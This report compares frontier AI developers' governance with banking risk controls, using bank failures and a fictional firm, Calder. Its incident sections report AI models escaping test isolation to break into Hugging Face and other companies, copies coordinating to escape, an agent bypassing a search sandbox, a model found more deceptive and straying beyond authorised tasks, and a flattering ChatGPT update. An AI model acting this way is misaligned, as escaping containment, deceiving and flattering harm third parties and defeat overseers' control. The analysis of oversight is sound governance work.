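Schuett thinks the three lines could help a developer in three ways. A company that assigns an owner to every risk is more likely to notice a risk without one, such as bias at Calder. Auditors may discover safeguards that exist only on paper. They can also investigate the company on behalf of its directors, most of whom work part-time and depend on what executives tell them.

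He argues separately for internal audit at developers of the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a company can do little about a model that has already spread, so its directors need to know early whether the safeguards work. Employees who fear retaliation could also take their concerns to the auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that, unlike an outside tester who sees one model for three weeks, internal auditors can examine a model, the product built around it and the company's decisions together, and can keep doing so as the systems change.

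Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that executives can win the auditors over, and that the benefit depends on how good the individual auditors are. He also found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The model's popularity is poor evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 per cent said their organisation used it, but some of those organisations later had scandals. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But managers who had just passed an audit may have felt safer whether or not the risk had fallen.

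The remaining argument rests on plausibility. It is decent support for closing gaps this way, because Calder found the gap in its arrangements for bias by filling in one table. It is weaker support for the claim that a second and third line will catch what the first line misses.

### How three lines can fail together

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the model after the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

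Three lines can give false security when they rely on the same records. As an invented example, suppose each line on its own misses one flaw in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the second and third lines work mostly from records that the first supplies, and 15 per cent of flaws never appear in those records, all three will miss at least 15 per cent, or about one in seven. A board that believes the 1-in-125 figure may take more risk than it would with only one check.

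The Commission's remedy was to make named individuals responsible. Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, so that it is harder for an executive to blame a committee. Making a named executive responsible for biased outputs at Calder would help more than adding another layer of checking.

In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) identified four reasons why the lines fail. Banks often reward the first line for profit more than for prudence. The second line is too close to the people it oversees and may come to share their appetite for risk. It also often lacks the expertise to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depends on the knowledge and judgement of individual auditors, which may be inadequate.

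They proposed a fourth line of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with the internal auditors. An internal auditor who distrusts the bank's model of its losses could then discuss it with a supervisor who has seen ten other banks' models. Critics reply that a fourth line complicates the system and may encourage everyone to rely on someone else. Both views are plausible, and the failure of an American bank in 2023 partly supports each.

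### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* in April 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed.

The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. It put much of this into long-term bonds that paid low, fixed interest. Bonds like these lose value when interest rates rise. Depositors could withdraw their money at any time, and deposit insurance did not cover most of it.

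The bank had a limit on how much value it could lose if interest rates rose, and had broken it on and off since 2017. Its estimate of that loss depended on how long it assumed deposits would stay. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds with an average life of about six years, and $100 billion of cheap deposits. If rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose roughly $12 billion. The deposits become more valuable, because the bank would have to pay more to borrow the money elsewhere. If the bank assumes the deposits will stay for two years, it gains about $4 billion on them and loses $8 billion overall. If it assumes four years, with the same bonds and customers, it gains $8 billion on the deposits and loses only $4 billion overall.

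In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank began assuming that its deposits would stay longer, which made the estimated loss much smaller without removing any risk. The Federal Reserve considered the change unsupported. The deposits were too recent for the bank to know how long they would stay, and rising rates usually make depositors leave sooner. The bank also removed some of its protection against rising rates, because it was more worried about how falling rates would affect its short-term profits.

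The chief risk officer was best placed to object but stepped down in the same month, and the bank took about eight months to find a successor. According to the review, the directors did not receive adequate information about the bank's risks and did not hold managers to account for them. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. They were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed the bank that day.

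The vacancy cannot be the main explanation, because the bank had been breaking its interest-rate limit for years while it had a chief risk officer. In May 2022 supervisors found serious weaknesses in its board oversight, risk management and internal audit, so even an excellent new officer would have had little support.

The fourth line also performed badly. Supervisors noticed problems with interest-rate risk in three successive examinations, from 2020 to 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. When the bank failed, they were preparing to lower its rating for that risk but had not made it fix the problems. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve was judging its own staff, which might have led it to blame the bank's managers too much, but it also admitted that its supervisors had been too slow.

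### What AI developers have in place

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official version of the three lines for AI. Under the Code, signatories should assign four tasks. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks. Executives and the managers below them own those risks. These risk owners are supported and monitored by at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the research or product work that creates the risks. An internal auditor or similar person assures the board that the system works, with outside help where appropriate. Signatories should also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for each task.

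Anthropic has given much of this work to one person. Its Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the safety policy, decides how to interpret it, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues before the officer and the chief executive approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the report only after that decision, unless the decision depends heavily on marginal risk.

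An officer with these powers can stop a release, which many risk departments cannot do. But somebody who approves a release has helped to take the risk, so they should not be the only person who challenges it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. A person with both jobs could not fill the Code's monitoring role, because the Code bars the executive in that role from running the research.

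Anthropic has some protection against a bad decision by the officer. Staff can report violations anonymously and send a complaint about the officer to a member of the board. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by its AI model, Claude, of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Claude may catch errors that tired people miss, but its review is no more independent than a bank trader's review of their own trading limits, because the assessment covers models like Claude.

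The policy gives outsiders a limited role. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The reviewer could confirm that the company published a report on time without assessing whether the model was safe. The policy requires outside review of the reasoning only when a model can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and suggested that the board should have to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. In April 2026, two months after the policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

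It is unclear whether the trust will use this power well. Anthropic describes its trustees as experts in fields including AI safety and national security, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. The group resembles a second line that can object to a decision but not block it. Above it, the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a release. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so its authority does not come from the investors.

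A committee that reviews releases may miss the decisions that matter most. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, points out that employees made many safety decisions before and during the attack on Hugging Face. They chose how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, what to do when copies began coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume training. The campaign is not neutral, but the problem it describes applies to any structure that places its checks at the point of release. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff.

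Google DeepMind relies on councils, and the February 2025 version of its framework named three that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, has led the first, and the company's chief operating officer has co-chaired the second. Senior people understand the models and can get things done, but they also run the organisation whose plans they are judging, so the councils are closer to a careful first line of defence than to an independent second one.

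Other companies' published frameworks leave similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft no marks for a central risk function or for naming people who challenge management. They gave it half marks for internal audit because they could not tell whether the auditors test the safeguards or only check that staff followed the procedure. Microsoft may well have people in these roles without mentioning them in its framework.

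A developer could also assign all four of the Code's tasks for weapons and loss-of-control risks and still have nobody responsible for the risk of biased job rankings.

### Outsiders with desks

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published.

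After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September 2026. That month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

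Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the largest published commitment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,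 says this sounds "a lot like" contract work. In the bank's terms, Goodfire would be helping the first line.

Apollo's terms for publication are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells an assessor something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

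Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

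The restrictions matter because one flaw in seven never reaches the records. Assessors would miss these flaws even with excellent access to the files, but an engineer might mention them in conversation. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, but it could do that by letting assessors talk to anyone and controlling what they publish.

Even so, the pilot gives loss of control a real fourth line, with experts who can say publicly that something is wrong. The announced work does not cover biased outputs or fraud. If other developers copy the pilot, embedded experts will work on loss of control, which is reasonable because outsiders find that harm the hardest to study from a distance. Checks for bias will depend on each developer's own staff and on academics who test the public product.

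### Can someone who knows less say no?

Calder's directors decide to appoint a chief risk officer. The head of alignment objects that nobody in the new office will understand the agents as well as the people who build them. This is probably true, but it is also true of banks, where few risk managers could do the traders' jobs.

The risk officer can challenge the researchers in many useful ways without knowing as much as they do. She can ask them to write down, before a test, which result would make them delay the release. If they get that result and still want to go ahead, she can notice without understanding the model. She can also order surprise drills and enforce Calder's rule that a new test must first run alongside the old one, extending it to changed assumptions like Silicon Valley Bank's.

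A risk officer's review stops working when the evidence requires expert judgement. Suppose the agents pass every test, but researchers must determine whether the agents recognised that they were being tested. A risk officer with a background in banking cannot judge the researchers' answer, and may end up approving whatever they tell her most confidently. To judge it, she needs her own researchers who are as good as the ones she is reviewing.

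Such people are scarce, and every one who joins the risk office stops building safeguards. Calder could lend her two alignment researchers for 18 months at a time. They would know where the weak points are, but they would also be judging friends' work and expecting to return to their old boss. The directors therefore let the risk officer, rather than the head of alignment, set their pay and write the reviews that determine their next promotion. Outside assessors, who don't have that conflict, can add expertise on the hardest questions.

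Pay creates a less obvious problem, because most employees of an AI company own some of its shares. Suppose Calder's risk officer owns $3 million of its shares, and a two-month release delay would reduce their value by a tenth. Delaying the release would cost her $300,000, even if her bonus didn't depend on release dates. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and Calder applies the same idea to its risk officer and auditors by paying them entirely in cash. It may lose some good candidates, since shares in AI companies have made many people rich.

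She must have the same rank as the head of research, and only the board can dismiss her. She may also read any log, speak to any employee without asking permission, and run tests on a reserved share of Calder's machines. Without that share, she would have to ask the head of research for computing power to check the head of research's work.

The directors approve 12 posts for the risk office and four for internal audit, on top of the 322 they have already approved. The staff who drew up the harm table move to the risk office, because they had been reporting to the head of research. The auditors report to the board and will examine all four harms, starting with loss of control.

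They also change who owns each risk. The head of alignment will still build the monitoring program, but the head of research, whose teams use the agents, becomes responsible for controlling them. The chief risk officer can refuse sign-off. For biased outputs, the seven people who measure the error-rate gap join the risk office. The head of the hiring product, who until now has never had to read their report, becomes the owner. He protests that he knows nothing about discrimination, but he decides which employers can use the product and what instructions they receive.

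## Acting when a limit is breached

Suppose that a year after its directors approved the new safety posts, the fictional company Calder has cut the error-rate gap in its hiring product from 5 percentage points to 1.8. Then an update to the model raises the gap to 2.5, above the stop level of 2. The head of the hiring product wants to keep selling while engineers retrain the model, and the chief risk officer wants to stop. Unless the company has already settled which of them decides, the product stays on sale while they argue.

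### Who decides, and how fast

The Financial Stability Board's principles make a bank's chief executive accountable for identifying breaches and reporting them promptly. Calder's directors write down who must act on a breach and by when.

| Step (all entries invented) | Biased job rankings | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Warning level | Gap of 1.5 points | An agent tries to change the monitoring program |
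| Who hears, and how soon | Head of the hiring product and chief risk officer, within two days | Head of research and chief risk officer, within an hour |
| Stop level | Gap of 2 points | An agent succeeds, or staff cannot rule that out within 30 minutes |
| What follows | The product goes off sale after five working days | The engineer on duty stops every agent at once |
| Who may grant an exception | The board's risk committee | The full board |
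| Longest exception | 90 days | 14 days |
| What Calder publishes | The gap, the reason and the end date, within 30 days | An account of the incident, within 15 days |

If the risk committee does nothing, the hiring product goes off sale on the sixth working day. The head of the product has to argue for keeping it on sale, whereas at most companies the risk officer would have to argue for withdrawing it.

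The committee can respond to a breach in three ways. It can require a fix that brings the gap back under 2 points. It can grant an exception, which keeps the limit but accepts the breach until a stated date. Or it can ask the full board to raise the limit, which means accepting more harm to applicants from then on. Managers who want a higher limit often ask for an exception and then renew it, so Calder allows only one exception per breach.

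The committee can work out how much extra harm an exception would allow. The limit of 2 points corresponds to $80 million of harm a year, or $40 million per point of the gap. At 2.5 points the product does harm at a rate of $100 million a year, $20 million over the limit, so a three-month exception allows about $5 million of extra harm. Calder could still meet its limit for the year by holding the gap to about 1.8 points in the other nine months.

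Catastrophic risks leave much less time to fix a breach, which is why the second column has the shorter exception. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. Three months at that level amounts to a 1-in-4,000 chance, two and a half times the allowance for the whole year, so the year's total would exceed the limit even if safeguards were perfect for the remaining nine months. Even a fortnight would use up nearly two-fifths of the allowance.

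When Calder's directors adopted their statement, the company was over all four limits and needed months to hire, so it could not have obeyed this rule. The directors published a single exception for the first year, with a target for each quarter. This was uncomfortable, because it meant admitting publicly that the company considered its own risks unacceptable but was carrying on.

### Lehman Brothers moved its limits

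The American investment bank Lehman Brothers raised its risk limits as it approached them, according to the March 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner in its bankruptcy. Lehman expressed its risk appetite as an amount it was prepared to lose in a year. Executives raised this amount from $2.3 billion for 2006 to $3.3 billion for 2007, then to $3.5 billion in September 2007 and $4 billion for 2008.

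Lehman's executives had a business reason for raising the limit. The bank had decided to keep more property and loans instead of selling them on, and when mortgage losses spread in 2007, they thought it could expand while competitors pulled back. A bank may decide to take more risk, and the honest way to do that is to raise the limit openly.

Lehman also ignored limits that it had not raised. It capped how much it could commit to any single loan for a company takeover, but made about 30 loans that broke the cap. By the last quarter of 2007, it was 70 per cent over its limit for commercial property and 100 per cent over its limit for loans to heavily indebted companies. Its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out its commercial property and private equity investments, even though these holdings were growing.

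Senior executives approved the deals behind these breaches, and the directors knew that Lehman was deliberately taking more risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised the firm, knew about the breaches and accepted them. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with $639 billion of assets.

Keeping to its limits might not have saved Lehman, because the bank also depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. But when lenders did refuse, the property was hard to sell. Lehman had set the limits itself and could overrule them. Valukas concluded that the executives' risk decisions were poor in hindsight but within the discretion the law gives managers.

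### Credit Suisse waited for a client to return its calls

Credit Suisse left its limits on Archegos Capital Management unchanged but did not enforce them. Archegos invested the fortune of the American trader Bill Hwang. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's directors and published its report in July 2021.

Archegos bet on shares through swaps with Credit Suisse. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos any gains on the shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. Archegos put down a deposit to cover losses it might fail to pay. In 2019 the bank cut the deposit on new swaps to 7.5 per cent of their value. If the shares then rose, the bank's exposure grew but the deposit did not.

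During 2020, the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted rose to more than ten times the limit of $20 million. Its estimate of the loss in a market crash was more than double a separate limit of $250 million. In September, a committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos and wanted it to post a larger deposit or reduce its positions, but set no deadline. The committee did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

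By then the business had proposed terms under which the deposit would rise with the risk, but Archegos cancelled all three calls arranged to discuss them. Between 11 and 19 March, with the proposal unanswered, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of gains, most of which it had a contractual right to hold back. It also let Archegos add almost $1.5 billion to its bets. Archegos defaulted on 26 March, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had earned it $16 million in 2020.

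The traders, the credit analysts and the committee all knew about the breaches, but the bank's top executives and directors heard of the danger only in the final week. Paul, Weiss found a "lackadaisical attitude" to risk but no fraud. Each person had done something, such as writing a memo or booking a call, but no rule required the trading to stop if those efforts failed, so the breach continued. A deadline in September would have cost the bank, at worst, a client worth $16 million a year.

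### OpenAI's pauses

Before any AI developers had to stop work, they had said they would do so in some circumstances. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked them to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if safeguards were missing. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of developers' policies. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work at least four times.

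In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. The company suspended research jobs in which its best models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. By 20 July it had also paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, which had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

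On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI paused work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Of the 2026 cases, this one came closest to a bank limit working as designed, because OpenAI had set the level in advance and acted while the evidence was still preliminary.

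On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week halt to reinforcement learning and a new rule for alerts. If its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the job. If Credit Suisse had had such a rule, it would have stopped the trading after the calls were cancelled.

The next serious incident came a month later, on 20 September. An agent doing a search exercise was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's summary of OpenAI's later account, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes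 later. Staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If the August rule applied to this alert, the job ran for well over an hour too long. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. Its explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), did not mention a number. The company's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but it had. Calder could also stop work when a safety assumption fails, at least for loss of control, where its probabilities are so uncertain. If an assumption such as "no agent can alter the monitoring program" turns out to be false, staff can stop without agreeing on the yearly chance of disaster.

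The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added two independent barriers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI alone judged whether it had met that condition. It also fixed the slowest part of its September response by building a central control that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop.

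In mid-September, OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can now propose that the company make an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement, 日本時事新聞 reported. The group is made up of OpenAI staff, so insiders must still agree before an embarrassing incident becomes public.

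*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. That was a bold claim, because Maundrill's magazine had already reported that Claude had escaped a test and breached three companies. Axios also noted that neither developer was stopping.

### A model that failed its tests

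In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The *Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

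Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the debate about it odd, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because outsiders could not tell how the company had made it. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that the more companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

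Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. The warning matters because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The company closed the breach properly if its engineers fixed the deception, but if they trained the model on scenarios like those in the tests, they may have improved the score and left the deception in place. Calder would check which happened by giving the risk office a set of tests that the engineers have never seen.

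### Anthropic crosses its research threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that:

- the company observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI; and
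- automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

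Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, since the total rate of progress would not have risen. The change is defensible, but it made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic crossed it four months later. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

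On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. This is similar to the doubling in the policy, but the policy covers capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

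Five days later, Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Using a forecast is sensible here, since a company that waited to observe runaway progress would respond late.

Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it crossed the threshold. The policy instead calls for projects including tests of Claude's tendencies that examine the model's internals as well as its answers, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. It also requires outside review if the company cuts important information from the public risk report. Reviewers get the fuller version within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic firmly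 commits to delay only when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic did delay training, twenty days after announcing that it had met the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training of the next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic is also withholding general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. The delay shows that Anthropic will pace the frontier on its own to a small extent, although Mowshowitz had concluded in October, from the share-sale filing, that it would not.

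How little the six-week training delay would slow dangerous capabilities is disputed. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so delaying one run need not delay everything that depends on it. The forecast does not cover whether the company's security will be better in January, which was Amodei's stated aim. If it is, the delay may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

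### Do frequent harms ever stop anything?

Developers do withdraw products over everyday harms, though the cases look different from those above.

| Company and date | Harm | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2024 | Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity | Suspended images of people | Public ridicule |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | Fraud using cloned voices | Limited its voice-copying tool to a few partners | Its own assessment before release |
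| OpenAI, April 2025 | An update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas | Withdrew the update within days | Users' complaints |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Distress and dependence among teenagers | Barred under-18s from open-ended chat | Lawsuits and regulators |
| xAI, January 2026 | Grok made sexualised images of real people | Restricted image editing | Outcry, investigations and national bans |

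These companies changed a feature and did not stop training a model. This is usually the right response, because a company can prevent harmful images by turning off image generation. None of the public accounts describes a company acting because a measurement had crossed a limit it had set beforehand. The voice tool was the only product held back before it had hurt anybody.

The flattery case comes closest to turning a frequent harm into a proper limit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests and users' ratings looked good. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when test results and ratings are good.

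Four of the five harms were also easy to see. Users could post a screenshot of a ridiculous picture or a fawning answer. A rejected job applicant has nothing similar to post, and large numbers of people will not complain about an error-rate gap of 2.5 points. A limit set in advance is therefore more necessary for biased rankings than for the harms in the table.

### Who can force a developer to act

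Bank supervisors can restrict a bank's business before it collapses. In February 2018, after the unwanted accounts and other abuses of customers at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance. This response to a frequent harm was one of the toughest penalties in American banking, and it lasted more than seven years. Supervisors can also require a risky bank to hold more capital, which makes its risk expensive immediately.

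Regulators do not always use these powers in time. In July 2023, after Credit Suisse had failed and UBS had bought it, American and British regulators fined UBS about $380 million over Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos.

The three main laws on the most capable AI models differ greatly in strength.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
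| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

Suppose Calder's sales are $4 billion a year and a two-month delay would cost it $300 million. California's $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. The European maximum of $120 million is still less than the cost of the delay, so the power to withdraw the model matters more than the fine. SB 53 does improve on Lehman's situation by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework.

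The RAISE Act's supervisors will work in the state department that regulates banks, which may help them recognise a breach that everyone is tolerating. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include this ban.

Regulators have more tools against a biased product than against a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act provides for national authorities to order high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, off the market. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition to watch shoppers, after its system wrongly identified people, especially women and people of colour, as likely thieves. The commission acted under a general law on unfair business practices, which applies without any threshold for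 catastrophe.

The US federal government mostly asks AI developers to act rather than requiring them to. In June, OpenAI agreed to let the government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). That month, officials also asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and they approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). White House requests are hard to refuse, but they depend on who is in office and what they want. In September, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

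Courts can act without a specialised regulator. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI says in its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models were running with reduced safeguards so that it could fully test their hacking abilities. Testers sometimes need to reduce safeguards, but doing so makes strong isolation more important. A judgment against OpenAI could persuade other developers to enforce their internal limits, although a lawsuit over a catastrophe would come too late for its victims.

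### Rivals, and the law against agreeing with them

The pressure to waive a limit is greatest when a competitor has just released something better. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company can relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Announcing the change is a safeguard, and better than what Lehman did, but the clause still lets the least careful company influence other companies' limits.

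OpenAI says its pauses hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where to set that threshold and how a company would pass, and companies would fight over both.

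Such agreements carry a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict supply together, and an agreement between two companies to release their models later resembles this, whatever their motive. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). According to Axios, the leading developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier.

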